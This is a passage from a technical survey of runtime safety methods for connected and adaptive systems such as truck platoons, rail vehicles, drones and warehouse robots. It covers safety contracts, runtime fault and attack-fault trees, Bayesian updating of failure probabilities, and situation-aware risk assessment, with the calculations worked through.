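A certificate of this kind switches between a few levels that engineers prepared in advance. Müller (2019), in *Contract-Based Safety Certification for the Dynamic Adaptation Behavior of Networked Embedded Systems*, argues that this suits machines that are connected once, such as a tractor and a baler, better than vehicles whose situation changes constantly. If essential evidence disappears and no prepared level fits, the systems lose their certification and have to negotiate again.

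His alternative, the dynamic safety contract, also processes numbers. (*Run time safety analysis for automotive systems* had used the same name for rules that a safety manager in a vehicle's software enforces.) Müller's contract for the distance in a platoon produces a value in metres instead of a yes or no:

- If the vehicle ahead reports no danger, the follower's tyres have grip, and both vehicles agree on their positions, the follower may keep a constant minimum distance at any speed.
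- If only the report from the vehicle ahead is missing, the follower has to notice braking by itself. The contract calculates a longer distance from the current speed.
- If grip or mutual detection is missing, the contract allows only a distance far too large for platooning.

The contract checks mutual detection by comparing two measurements of the same gap, one from the front vehicle's rear sensors and one from the follower's front sensors. If both measurements have high confidence but disagree, the contract reports a sensor inconsistency.

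The constant minimum distance relies on the follower being able to brake as hard as the vehicle ahead. This may not be true in a mixed-brand platoon, so the contract would also need a condition on braking ability.

Numbers allow a finer reaction, but Müller gives up some openness in return. The vehicles negotiate how to cooperate before they start, and the links between their contracts then stay fixed, because negotiating while driving would take time and make the behaviour harder to predict. He tested the approach in simulation, with no more than five connected contracts, and notes that the simulation could not reproduce tyre grip realistically. The results support the logic of the contracts but do not show how reliably real vehicles could supply the evidence.

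### Objections and replies

A weakness of ConSerts is that every condition is either true or false. A radio delay of 299 ms supports the small distance and a delay of 301 ms rules it out, although the danger is almost the same. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges this and suggests using probabilities and fuzzy values as a next step. Other researchers have since pursued this with Bayesian networks.

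They also consider the simple logic an advantage because engineers can develop it to a high safety integrity with established methods. Figures from Fraunhofer IESE make this plausible. The monitors it generates have about 150 fixed lines of code plus ten for each element of the certificate, so a certificate with 20 elements needs about 350 lines, which a person can review. In 2022, the compiler that turns this code into a running program still lacked a comparable check.

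Engineers must also foresee every variant. Schneider and colleagues reply that choosing among several foreseen variants is already a large improvement on a single worst case. This is a good answer for performance but a weaker one for safety, because if nobody thought of oil on the road when writing the conditions, all of them can be true while the guarantee is false, and the monitor cannot detect this. Some newer methods look ahead to future configurations, but this helps only with configurations that the model can represent.

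The need for a shared vocabulary may be the largest practical obstacle. The software compares service types and ranges, so it would accept a match even if two manufacturers meant different things by "speed error". Fraunhofer IESE expects standards bodies to define the terms for each industry. Schneider and colleagues admit that the lack of common formats and protocols is holding the approach back. They also admit that without reliable information from its partners, a system has to return to worst-case assumptions.

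Even with an agreed format, an industry has to decide how much detail its systems should exchange. One of the signals in Müller's platoon, "Platooning OK", combines several judgements by the vehicle ahead, and he concedes that it is hardly usable for anything other than platooning. Simpler signals, such as a measured distance, suit many purposes, but the vehicles must exchange more of them, and each additional signal can fail.

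The most serious objection, which Trapp and Schneider raised themselves, is that safe parts can form an unsafe whole. For example, seven trucks may each keep a certified distance from the truck ahead while small speed corrections grow from one truck to the next. Schneider and colleagues propose putting one system in charge while the systems cooperate. Its engineers analyse the hazards of the whole application and specify what they need from the other systems as demands. In Schneider and colleagues' farming example, manufacturers agree that the application on the baler, which steers the tractor and sets its speed, is responsible for the combination. Certificates can also include runtime evidence about the combination.

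This reply works if the engineers of the responsible system know what can go wrong between the parts, as they probably do for a baler and a tractor. For the seven trucks, someone has to recognise the growing corrections as a hazard and work out a condition that prevents them, and the certificates do not help with either task. Responsibility is also harder to assign among equals. Möhrle (2020) describes a concept for adaptable factories where machines negotiate their contracts with each other, without human involvement, and obtain a safety case for the whole group. Müller leaves group behaviour out of his work, partly because it raises the question of who is liable for damage.

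In *CoSafe* (2026), roadside equipment monitors several automated vehicles at once, identifies those whose planned paths may lead to a safety violation, and gives them new, compatible paths. This addresses conflicts that no single vehicle's safety check would find, and the vehicles don't need to exchange certificates. However, it works only where this equipment covers the road, whereas a platoon has to remain safe for the entire journey.

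## Computing the risk of a reconfiguration before it happens

*Runtime Safety Analysis for Safe Reconfiguration* (Priesterjahn, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2012) presents a method that calculates the risk of a configuration before the system enters it, and blocks any change that would make the risk too high. A ConSert, by contrast, does not cover the changes that may follow a connection, and its true-or-false conditions cannot express how likely an accident is.

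### Looking several changes ahead

The method represents a configuration as a graph, with components as nodes and communication links as edges. Engineers describe each possible reconfiguration with a rule that replaces one pattern in the graph with another. For example, one rule gives a car a port for communicating with the car behind it, and another gives it a port for the car ahead. Each rule belongs to a transition in the car's state machine, so a car driving alone can join a platoon but cannot leave one.

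The software then works through five steps:

1. It applies every rule that fits the current configuration, then every rule that fits the results, and so on for a fixed number of changes.
2. It merges identical configurations. Two cars can create their ports in either order, but they end up connected in the same way, so one analysis is enough.
3. It assembles a fault tree for each configuration. Every component comes with a small tree, prepared by its engineers, that traces wrong outputs to internal errors or wrong inputs. Wherever a link joins an output to an input, the software joins the two trees.
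4. It calculates the probability of each hazard and multiplies it by a number for the severity of the accident.
5. If the highest risk in a configuration exceeds a fixed limit, it blocks the change that leads there.

One car runs this analysis for the whole platoon. A car that wants to join sends its fault models and rules, and lists the cars it would connect to. Each car has its own risk manager, which can block a reconfiguration. When a passenger boards, only the severity changes, so the managers can update the risk using the probabilities they already have.

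### Two cars form a platoon

In Priesterjahn and colleagues' example, the hazard is that a car drives at the wrong speed, which may lead to a collision. Each car has two speed sensors, and an error in either one is enough to cause the hazard. Each sensor in car 1 fails with a probability of 5·10⁻⁵, which gives a hazard probability of about 10⁻⁴. The sensors in car 2 are ten times as likely to fail, so its hazard probability is about 10⁻³.

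In the platoon, car 2 sends car 1 a reference speed. An error in any of the four sensors can now give car 1 the wrong speed:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)(1 − 10⁻³) ≈ 1.1·10⁻³

Car 1 is empty and has severity 1, while car 2 carries four passengers and has severity 4. The method uses the higher value, 4, for the platoon.

| Configuration | Hazard probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 alone | 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 10⁻⁴ |
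| Car 2 alone | 10⁻³ | 4 | 4·10⁻³ |
| Car 1 in the platoon | 1.1·10⁻³ | 4 | 4.4·10⁻³ |

The limit is 5·10⁻⁴, so the software blocks the connection. (The published text has 11·10⁻³ and 44·10⁻³ in the last row, ten times what its own formula gives. The decision is the same either way.)

Joining would have raised the risk for car 1 by a factor of 44. But car 2 already exceeds the limit eightfold before joining, and refusing the connection does not make its passengers any safer. The method can keep an acceptable configuration from becoming unacceptable, but it cannot lower the risk of one that is already too risky. Priesterjahn and colleagues leave that to future work, in which the system would actively switch to a configuration with lower hazard probabilities.

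A second example makes a better case for the method. It comes from Priesterjahn (2013), in *Analyzing Self-healing Operations in Mechatronic Systems*, and concerns the RailCab, an autonomous rail vehicle that also drives in platoons. The RailCab drives at the wrong speed if both speed sensors fail (probability 0.01), if its satellite receiver fails (0.1) or if its radio link fails (0.1). These probabilities are far too high for a real vehicle, but they keep the arithmetic simple:

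1 − (1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.198

This is just below the limit of 0.2. A vehicle from another manufacturer depends on a single satellite receiver, which fails with probability 0.1, so it is also acceptable by itself. If the RailCab takes its speed from this vehicle, the RailCab's hazard probability rises to 0.278 and the software refuses the connection. No engineer had to foresee this pairing for the software to reject it.

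### Changes that the system must allow

Some transitions have to go ahead regardless of the analysis result. A vehicle with a broken sensor must be able to switch to a backup. Two vehicles that have agreed to form a platoon must both finish setting it up, since otherwise one would rely on messages that the other never sends. A vehicle must also always be able to leave a platoon.

Engineers mark each transition as blockable or required. Before the software allows a blockable transition, it examines every configuration the vehicle could reach before the next blockable transition. If any of those configurations is too risky, it blocks the first transition. Suppose a truck can refuse to join a platoon but must switch to its own sensors if the radio fails. If driving at a short gap on its own sensors is too dangerous, the software stops the truck from joining, even though the platoon is safe while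 the radio works.

This rule also sets a minimum look-ahead. If a truck can go through four required transitions in a row, an analysis that stops after three may approve a path that ends unsafely.

Required changes also have to happen quickly enough, which an ordinary fault tree can't check because it contains no times. The RailCab's figure of 0.198 assumes that the vehicle replaces a faulty distance sensor before the wrong value does any harm. In Priesterjahn's model, the vehicle takes up to 8 time units to detect the error, up to 53 more to begin the replacement, and up to another 86 to complete it, so the wrong value has up to 147 time units to spread. If it has reached the speed controller by then, removing the sensor no longer helps. Without a successful replacement, the hazard probability is again 0.278, which is too high even for a RailCab driving alone. Priesterjahn implemented this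 timing analysis for use during development, but had not yet added it to the software that blocks changes while the system is running.

### Trees that include attacks

The fault trees in these examples contain only random errors. In the drone built by Pekaric and colleagues, a toolchain called SAFT-GT adds deliberate attacks and generates that part of the tree automatically. The drone receives its route over Wi-Fi from a control computer. Safety experts draw a fault tree for each hazard, such as the drone flying into a person, and mark the events that an attacker could also cause. After a reconfiguration, SAFT-GT does the following:

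- It finds out which programs are running and which of them exchange messages.
- It lists the software libraries that these programs use, with their versions.
- It searches public databases for known vulnerabilities in those versions. For each vulnerable component, it builds an attack tree, a diagram of the steps that an attacker needs.
- It attaches the attack trees to the marked events, using connecting pieces that security experts prepared in advance. The result is an attack-fault tree.

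In a simplified version, the drone hits a person if a rotor is damaged (probability 0.7), if the computer miscalculates the route (0.2) or if control messages get lost. An attacker can cause the loss by identifying the receiving programs (0.1) and flooding them with traffic (0.8), so the attack succeeds with probability 0.08. With these illustrative values, the attack raises the probability that the drone hits a person from 0.76 to about 0.78.

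The full version also has to represent time, because some attacks work only if their steps happen in a certain order. SAFT-GT therefore converts the result into a dynamic fault tree, whose gates can depend on the order of events. It passes this tree to Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which calculates the mean time to failure. This is the average time until the hazard occurs, so a shorter time means a higher risk.

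For this calculation, every event needs a rate. SAFT-GT takes the rates of attacks from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a public estimate of how likely attackers are to use a given vulnerability. It treats a score *p* as the probability of a successful attack within 30 days and assumes that the rate is constant:

λ = −ln(1 − *p*) / 30 days

A vulnerability with a score of 0.1 gives a mean of about 285 days until the attack succeeds. If someone then publishes another vulnerability with a score of 0.2 that has the same effect, the two rates add and the mean falls to 91 days, even though the drone hasn't changed.

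Pekaric and colleagues advise against relying on SAFT-GT's absolute values. Attackers choose their targets and react to defences, so a constant rate describes them only crudely. The values are better suited to comparing the risk of two configurations, or of the same configuration before and after a new vulnerability appears. They are a weak basis for the kind of fixed limit that Priesterjahn and colleagues use to block changes.

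SAFT-GT is also slow. For a test system of 21 programs with 265 software dependencies and 77 relevant vulnerabilities, the tree for injury to a person grew to 1,845 nodes.

| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
| Find the running programs and their messages | 5 s |
| List their libraries | 274 s |
| Search for vulnerabilities and generate attack trees | 553 s |
| Build the attack-fault tree | 22 s |
| Convert it and run Storm | 4 s |

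Each reconfiguration requires a complete run of these steps, which takes more than 14 minutes. The drone is already in its new configuration during that time, so the result can influence only later decisions. Most of the delay comes from collecting information. If the drone prepared trees for its likely next configurations in advance, only the final 4 s would remain.

Pekaric and colleagues also presented SAFT-GT to seven researchers at a two-hour workshop. Six of them rated the overall approach as relevant or very relevant. One said it was applicable and six were neutral, although they answered before hearing how the trees are combined. One participant was sceptical of the calculated figures because many successful attacks never appear in any database. None of the seven tried the software. Pekaric and colleagues conclude that the approach is relevant and applicable, but the survey supports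 only the claim that it is relevant.

### Updating failure probabilities in operation

If a sensor fails more often than its manufacturer expected, a fault tree that uses the manufacturer's figure will underestimate the risk. Runtime quantitative verification corrects such figures using data collected while the system runs. In *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012) describe the system with a Markov model, a set of states in which the probability of each transition depends only on the current state.

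A system is correct if *S*, *D* ⊨ *R*, meaning that its design *S* satisfies the requirements *R* under the assumptions *D*. This is close to Rushby's form of a safety case, but here the assumptions include failure probabilities and a requirement can set an upper bound on a probability. The system keeps *D* up to date and checks *R* again after each update.

Their example is a medical service that analyses a patient's data and raises an alarm if necessary. Four states are enough to check one of its requirements:

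- In the first state, the service analyses the data. This fails with probability *y* = 0.0015 and otherwise leads to a result.
- In the second state, the service has a result. With probability 0.12, the result calls for an alarm.
- In the third state, the service sends the alarm. This fails with probability *x* = 0.04.
- The fourth state is the failed alarm.

The requirement is that an analysis leads to a failed alarm with a probability of at most 0.005. Multiplying along the path gives

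(1 − *y*) × 0.12 × *x* = 0.9985 × 0.12 × 0.04 ≈ 0.0048

so the service meets the requirement, but only just. It would violate it if *x* rose above 0.0417.

Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, set out the usual rule for updating such a probability. If the old estimate is *p*₀, and the system trusts it as much as *n*₀ observations, then *k* failures in *n* new attempts change the estimate to

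(*n*₀*p*₀ + *k*) / (*n*₀ + *n*)

Suppose the old value of 0.04 counts as 1,000 observations and 30 of the next 500 alarms fail. The new estimate of *x* is 70/1,500, or about 0.047. The probability in the requirement rises to 0.0056, which is too high. The planner can then look for another alarm provider. One that fails 3% of the time would lower the probability to 0.0036.

Patients can also trigger the alarm themselves, and those attempts are evidence about *x*, so the service can predict a violation before any alarm has failed after an analysis.

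The result depends heavily on *n*₀. If the old estimate counts as 10,000 observations, the same 30 failures raise *x* only to 0.041 and the requirement still appears to hold. A high *n*₀ keeps the system from overreacting to a chance run of failures, but it also delays the response when a component has deteriorated. For a safety requirement, engineers would have to justify *n*₀ as carefully as the failure probability.

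The first estimate is a problem as well, because experts rarely know the probability of an individual transition. Gerasimou and Zhao work backwards from results that people can observe. One of their examples is a fruit-picking robot. It gets into position with probability *p*, fails to pick the fruit with probability *f*, and after a failure tries again with probability *r*. Each new attempt starts from the beginning, so the overall probability of success *P* satisfies *P* = *p*[(1 − *f*) + *frP*], which gives

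*P* = *p*(1 − *f*) / (1 − *pfr*)

If the robot succeeded in 80% of 200 earlier missions, software can search for values of *p*, *f* and *r* that fit this success rate and other measurements, such as the average mission duration. Many combinations may fit equally well, so the observations narrow the estimates but may not determine a single value for each.

Software can derive such formulas once, during development, and insert new values during operation, which reduces the check to simple arithmetic. But each formula is valid for only one model structure. If another truck joins the platoon, the model gains states and transitions and needs a new formula. The method therefore handles changes in failure rates well but is much less useful when unknown systems connect.

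Another way to save time is statistical model checking, which estimates a probability from many simulated runs. *ActivFORMS* (2019) compares the two approaches on a sensor network, where the system fills in signal quality and traffic as it operates. But Pekaric and colleagues rejected simulation for their drone because reliable results would have required at least 100,000 runs.

Calinescu and colleagues applied their approach to power management, data centres and the choice of online services, none of which tests physical safety. They found the computing effort acceptable for small and medium-sized systems. Later work on robots comes closer to testing physical safety. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a review, describes robots whose control software repeatedly solves probabilistic models as their map of the surroundings changes, and mentions work that includes learned perception. ENTRUST,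 a method for building safety cases for adaptive systems, relies on the same kind of verification. If engineers cannot write the model, a system may be able to learn it from data. In the experiments in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026), monitors based on learned Markov models were more accurate and more cautious than alternatives without a model.

### Computing time, failure rates and unknown hazards

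Looking further ahead quickly increases the computation required. If ten changes are possible at every point, there are 1,000 sequences of three changes and a million sequences of six. Merging identical configurations removes many cases, but each remaining configuration still needs its own fault tree analysis.

Priesterjahn and colleagues report no run times for the risk calculation. The closest evidence is Priesterjahn's test of the timing analysis, on a machine with 72 GB of memory. Analyzing the RailCab's speed control took 20 s. For artificial models, shape affected the run time more than size did. A fault model with 86 nodes in long chains took 43 s, while one with 76 nodes in a branching tree took 5.7 hours, and the next larger tree exhausted the memory. In all these tests, the software examined only the part of the model that the change affects. For a chain-like model with 286 nodes,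 this cut the time from 3.5 hours to 14 minutes.

Priesterjahn limits the size and branching of the models, so that engineers can calculate the longest possible run time, and uses a separate computer. A truck can wait for the result before joining a platoon, but the software has to finish analysing cut-ins before the platoon forms.

More computing power would not make the failure rates more reliable. Multiplying the probabilities of two sensor failures is correct only if the failures are independent. In the RailCab, the two speed sensors fail together with probability 0.01. If mud could disable both at once with probability 0.1, the hazard probability for the vehicle alone would be 0.271 instead of 0.198, which is above the limit. Observation in operation can eventually correct the rate for a sensor that fails often, but a failure with a rate of 5·10⁻⁵ occurs on average only once in 20,000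 opportunities.

The calculation also covers only the hazards and errors included in the models, as Priesterjahn and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the growing speed corrections in a platoon of seven trucks involve no failed component, so they appear in none of the fault trees. Bhardwaj and Liggesmeyer (2017), who assess the risk of reconfigurations in open adaptive systems, also build on safety analysis from design time. In a mixed-brand platoon, the quality of that analysis will vary between manufacturers. A truck whose fault model leaves out an error looks safer than a truck with a complete model, so an assessor would have to approve the models before any platoon relied on them.

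## Estimating the current risk from uncertain evidence

A fault tree can predict how likely a truck is to get too close to the one ahead. In operation, the truck also has to estimate whether it is too close now, even if sensor readings conflict or a message is late. A ConSert's true-or-false conditions cannot express this uncertainty, so Kabir and colleagues use a Bayesian network, a graph of linked variables whose probabilities change as evidence arrives.

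Suppose that a follower's gap is too short 5% of the time. Its distance sensor reports "too short" in 90% of those cases, but also in 10% of the cases where the gap is fine. After one such report, the probability that the gap really is too short is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

If the truck ahead measures the same gap with an equally good sensor and agrees, the probability rises to 0.81. This second step again assumes independent errors. If spray from a wet road tends to mislead both sensors, engineers have to add the spray to the network as a common cause.

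Arrows in the graph show which variables directly influence which others. The variables with arrows pointing to *V* are its parents, and the probability of any complete combination of values is

P(*V*₁, …, *V*ₙ) = P(*V*₁ | parents of *V*₁) × … × P(*V*ₙ | parents of *V*ₙ)

Engineers therefore need only a small table for each variable. Ten yes-or-no variables with at most two parents each require at most 40 numbers, whereas a single table of all combinations would need 1,023.

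### Six states for a following truck

Kabir and colleagues divide the work into six steps. Engineers carry out the first three during design:

1. They describe every state the vehicle can be in, using a state machine.
2. They judge whether each state meets the safety goals and assign an action to it.
3. They work out which conditions reveal the current state and build the network from them.

The vehicle repeats the other three in operation:

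4. It enters its own measurements and the data from other vehicles as evidence.
5. The network recalculates the probability of each state.
6. The vehicle selects the action for the state it is in.

Their example is a platoon of two vehicles that has already formed. The follower must keep a safe distance and obey the speed limit, which gives six states:

| State | Distance | Speed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
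| S0 | Safe | Legal | Continue driving |
| S1 | Safe | Too high | Decelerate to the limit |
| S2 | Too short | Legal | Decelerate until the distance is safe |
| S3 | Too short | Too high | Decelerate until both are in order |
| S4 | Far too short | Too high | Brake to a stop |
| S5 | Distance or speed limit not verifiable | | Switch to plain adaptive cruise control |

The vehicle ahead can hide road signs, so the network accepts a speed limit only if other vehicles or roadside equipment confirm it. It accepts a distance only if the two vehicles detect each other and their measurements differ by at most 0.5 m. The minimum safe distance comes from a separate calculation, so the example leaves out uncertainty about the brakes.

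Kabir and colleagues generated test cases at random and published one for each state. Three of them are:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance measured by follower | 6.0 m | 4.0 m | 5.5 m |
| Distance measured by leader | 6.2 m | 3.9 m | 6.2 m |
| Safe distance | 5.0 m | 5.0 m | 5.0 m |
| Speed | 48 mph | 47 mph | 48 mph |
| Speed limit | 50 mph | 50 mph | 50 mph |
| Limit confirmed | Yes | Yes | No |
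| State | S0 | S2 | S5 |

In case 6, the measurements differ by 0.7 m and nobody has confirmed the speed limit. Either problem is enough for S5.

These cases show that the logic works when every input is certain, but true-or-false rules could also handle such inputs. The cases also reveal a gap in the list of states. In the test case for S4, the follower is 1.8 m behind the leader and 7 mph over the limit, so it has to brake to a stop. At the same distance but a legal speed, it would match the description of S2 and only decelerate. A network cannot correct this kind of mistake because it only estimates which of the listed states applies.

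### Acting on the most likely state

In a second version of the example, the inputs are probabilities, such as an 80% chance that the speed is within the limit. The network then gives 53% for S0, 13% for S1, 6% for S2, 1% for S3, 0% for S4 and 26% for S5. (These total 99%, presumably because of rounding.) Kabir and colleagues select the most likely state, S0, so the vehicle continues driving, even though the probability that it is in another state is about 47%.

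The other states differ in seriousness. There is a 13% chance that the vehicle is merely driving too fast, a 7% chance that the gap is too short, and a 26% chance that the vehicle cannot verify its situation. Choosing the most likely state ignores these differences in seriousness, so it gives the best decision on average only if every wrong choice does the same amount of harm.

An alternative from decision theory is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. For each action, the vehicle multiplies the loss in each state by the probability of that state and adds up the results. The losses below are illustrative, and one unit is the loss from briefly slowing down for no reason. S4 is omitted because its probability is 0%.

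| Action | S0 (53%) | S1 (13%) | S2 or S3 (7%) | S5 (26%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue driving | 0 | 5 | 100 | 20 | 12.85 |
| Decelerate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.13 |
| Switch to plain cruise control | 2 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 2.28 |
| Brake to a stop | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 29.70 |

Decelerating corrects the speed and the gap but still relies on data that the vehicle may not be able to verify. Switching to plain cruise control removes that dependence, but the longer gap takes a few seconds to open. Stopping on a highway is dangerous in every state.

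With these numbers, the vehicle should switch to plain cruise control. The preference for switching over decelerating is not robust, because decelerating would be slightly better if the loss from an unnecessary switch were 4 units instead of 2. Continuing is a poor choice in both cases. It would become the best one only if all its losses were less than about a fifth of those in the table.

If the vehicle can only slow down or drive on, the method reduces to a threshold on the probability of a short gap. The vehicle should slow down when that probability exceeds *c*/(*c* + *C*), where *c* is the loss from slowing down unnecessarily and *C* is the loss from driving on with a short gap. For losses of 1 and 100, the threshold is about 1%. If the vehicle instead acted on whichever state was more likely, the threshold would be 50%, however large *C* is.

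Kabir and colleagues consider severity only when two states are roughly tied for the highest probability. Predefined rules then determine which state is chosen, for example the more safety-critical one. If S0 has a probability of 45% and S4 has 44%, the vehicle might brake to a stop, but at 55% and 34% it would drive on.

Using expected loss requires engineers to defend a number that compares an injury with a delay. Choosing the most likely state also involves such a comparison, since it treats the two as equal. A more serious problem with expected loss is that an average can hide a rare disaster. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026), which uses a Bayesian network to plan routes for autonomous ships, suggests other measures for future work, including conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. For the worst 5%, it is 100 for continuing and 10 for either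 milder response, so both this measure and expected loss rule out continuing here. The ship planner also keeps the highest risk on any part of the route below a fixed limit, so a long safe stretch can't compensate for a dangerous one.

Kabir and colleagues assume that designers foresee every state and that the outcome of each action is certain. Expected loss can be calculated without the second assumption. If the switch to plain cruise control failed 5% of the time and left the vehicle as it was, its expected loss would rise from 2.28 to 0.95 × 2.28 + 0.05 × 12.85 ≈ 2.81, which is still the lowest. Repeating the estimate also helps, because the next round of evidence can show that an action has not worked.

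### Judging the situation instead of assuming the worst

The six states describe what the follower is doing, and dynamic risk assessment adds what other road users are about to do. Schneider and colleagues distinguish this assessment from checking a system's own capabilities, which ConSerts do. The same fault can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. A vehicle that can distinguish these situations can keep operating with a minor fault where a worst-case design would have stopped it. It can also slow down to make a possible accident less severe.

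The main motive for estimating current risk is performance. According to Fraunhofer's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023), worst-case calculations reduce speed, and passengers in German carmakers' pilot studies found automated vehicles slow and hesitant. Schneider and colleagues add that human drivers often break the distance rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, so a vehicle that always obeys them may be overly cautious.

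Reich and Trapp (2020), in *SINADRA*, proposed a framework for situation-aware dynamic risk assessment that is meant to imitate how people reason about risk. Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*, turned it into open-source software with four stages:

1. The software identifies the class of situation, such as following a car on a highway.
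2. A Bayesian network estimates what the other road user intends to do. It uses causes that are visible before the behaviour changes, such as a slow vehicle merging ahead of the car.
3. The software generates a range of likely trajectories from those intentions.
4. It rates the risk that they create for the vehicle's own plan.

For example, the leading truck of a platoon might be 25 m behind a car, with both driving at 25 m/s. If the truck reacts after 0.5 s and brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 75 m to stop. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 39 m, which leaves the truck only 64 m, and the truck hits it at about 10 m/s. If the car brakes at 4 m/s², the truck stops in time. A worst-case rule would assume the harder braking and require a gap of at least 36 m at all times.

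Suppose the network estimates the probability of hard braking in the next few seconds at 0.1% on a clear road and 5% when a slow vehicle is merging ahead. The risk of this collision is 50 times higher in the second situation. Depending on its risk limit, the truck could keep the 25 m gap on the clear road and lengthen it as soon as the merging vehicle appears.

The saving depends on the 0.1% estimate being right. If debris that the truck cannot see makes hard braking ten times as likely, the risk is also ten times as high, and the truck has no evidence of the increase. The 36 m gap would protect the truck either way, but a margin that large is often unnecessary. Dynamic risk assessment replaces it with reliance on an estimated probability, which may be wrong.

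Reich, Wellstein and their co-developers demonstrated the software in the driving simulator CARLA, where it estimated the risk that a vehicle in front would brake. This illustrates how the four stages work together but is not evidence that the method prevents accidents.

Fraunhofer IESE and the Japanese company Hitachi combined SINADRA with ConSerts for mobile warehouse robots that share their paths with workers. The robot can use a person's current task, or how people have previously moved at the same spot, to estimate how likely the person is to step in front of it. Fraunhofer IESE predicted that the robots' movements would take 20% less time where people and robots travel in similar directions. In 2023, the project manager Rasmus Adler said that the approach worked very well in simple environments such as warehouses, and that Hitachi planned to use it in driverless forklifts. The approach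 still needed further work for complex road traffic.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessment Enabling Automated Interventions for Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Leite, Schneider and Adler (2019) address a similar problem in pumps that let patients give themselves painkillers. They built a Bayesian network that estimates risk from both the patient's condition and how well the equipment can detect a change in it. If a nurse removes a heart-rate sensor or replaces it with a less dependable one, the estimated risk can change even though the patient's health has not. They tested the approach in a simulated clinical environment.

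### Recent evaluations

The most direct comparison with worst-case rules concerns cars that cut in. In *Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, Talluri, Madsen and Weidl (2025) simulated many combinations of speed, distance and sideways movement. They used a dynamic Bayesian network, which links copies of the same network over successive moments so that earlier observations influence the current estimate. The network updates every 0.1 s and uses a car's sideways speed and position to detect that it is about to change lanes.

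| Model | Crashes at 10–60 km/h | Crashes at 70–130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Bayesian network | 6.81% | 9.22% |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 5.52% | 10.62% |
| Fuzzy safety model | 5.66% | 11.75% |
| Model from UN Regulation 157 | 14.14% | 20.43% |
| Human-driver model | 23.40% | 25.30% |

Compared with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the network had about 13% fewer crashes at high speed but about 23% more at low speed. These percentages are shares of deliberately difficult scenarios and do not predict accident rates on real roads. In one scenario, a car at 10 km/h cuts in 41 m ahead of a vehicle at 90 km/h. The network began braking after 0.5 s and avoided the crash. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the fuzzy model began braking after 1.3 s and crashed.

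The advantage at high speed probably comes from detecting the lane change earlier. Only the part of the network that does this produces graded probabilities, while the two safety checks return 0 or 1. The results therefore support predicting what other drivers will do, but they provide little evidence about whether a graded estimate of risk leads to better decisions. The figures for time to collision are harder to use because, in one table, the network has shorter times than the human-driver model and the difference is listed as an improvement.

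Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. In *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026), the times needed to calculate the probability of a collision and the full risk, including severity, differed by at most about 8 millionths of a second.

Other methods reuse engineers' existing safety analysis. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) estimates risk from bow-tie diagrams, which trace the paths from causes through a hazard to its consequences and mark the measures that can interrupt them. The team tested it on a car and an underwater vehicle, both simulated. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) converts a fault tree into a Bayesian network for automated parking, turning each event into a variable and each AND or OR gate into a table of probabilities. In the CARLA simulator,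 the network updated the confidence assigned to the car's object detection as the weather changed. The paper is a proof of concept and gives no accident or false-alarm rates.

### Assuring the risk monitor

A monitor that permits shorter gaps can cause an accident if it underestimates the risk, so it needs its own safety argument. Bayesian networks have an advantage here because engineers can read the graph and question each arrow. Reich and Trapp outlined a process for constructing and assuring such networks, and later work on SINADRA traced the models back to the safety analysis from development.

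The probabilities are harder to check than the graph. Experts set the first values for the parking system, and engineers can refine them with simulation data, but the data may introduce errors too. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also let software learn the conditions in which the car may operate. One learned rule for fast driving in heavy rain accepts visibility up to about 2,600 m and rejects anything clearer. This makes little physical sense and is probably an artifact of the data. A person can spot such an error in a short list of rules, but might miss it among hundreds of table entries.

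Observation can test whether a probability is realistic. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of hard braking on a clear road is below 0.1%, engineers need about 3,000 independent observations with no hard braking. For a probability below one in a million, they need about three million, and they have to repeat the test for each class of situation. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* leaves this calibration outside its scope, although its risk limit is meaningful only if the network's values are.

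Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, doubt that a single network for a whole system is practical, because it would have to capture every relevant dependency and would be particularly difficult to build and maintain. This is a change of emphasis for Trapp, who helped to develop SINADRA. *CUBICS* instead estimates the reliability of one component at a time, separately for situations such as rain at night, and leaves the rest of the safety case to other kinds of argument. It also records how much evidence supports each estimate. With *n* observations and two possible outcomes, the uncertainty is typically 2/(*n* + 2). Nine successes in ten trials leave an uncertainty of 0.17, while 900 in 1,000 leave 0.002. In Kabir and colleagues' example, the 53% could rest on either amount of evidence, and the vehicle would act the same way.

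Schneider and colleagues consider it an open question whether safety measures for such risk models can be as effective as those for conventional software. They propose layers of protection, in which the risk monitor works in an outer layer and ideally prevents most dangerous situations, while a simpler, conventionally developed mechanism is responsible for safety. *Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (2023) follows this pattern. A SINADRA network predicts another road user's behaviour, and the controller plans a path that keeps the probability of violating a safety constraint below a chosen value. If a violation occurs anyway, an emergency braking assistant takes over.

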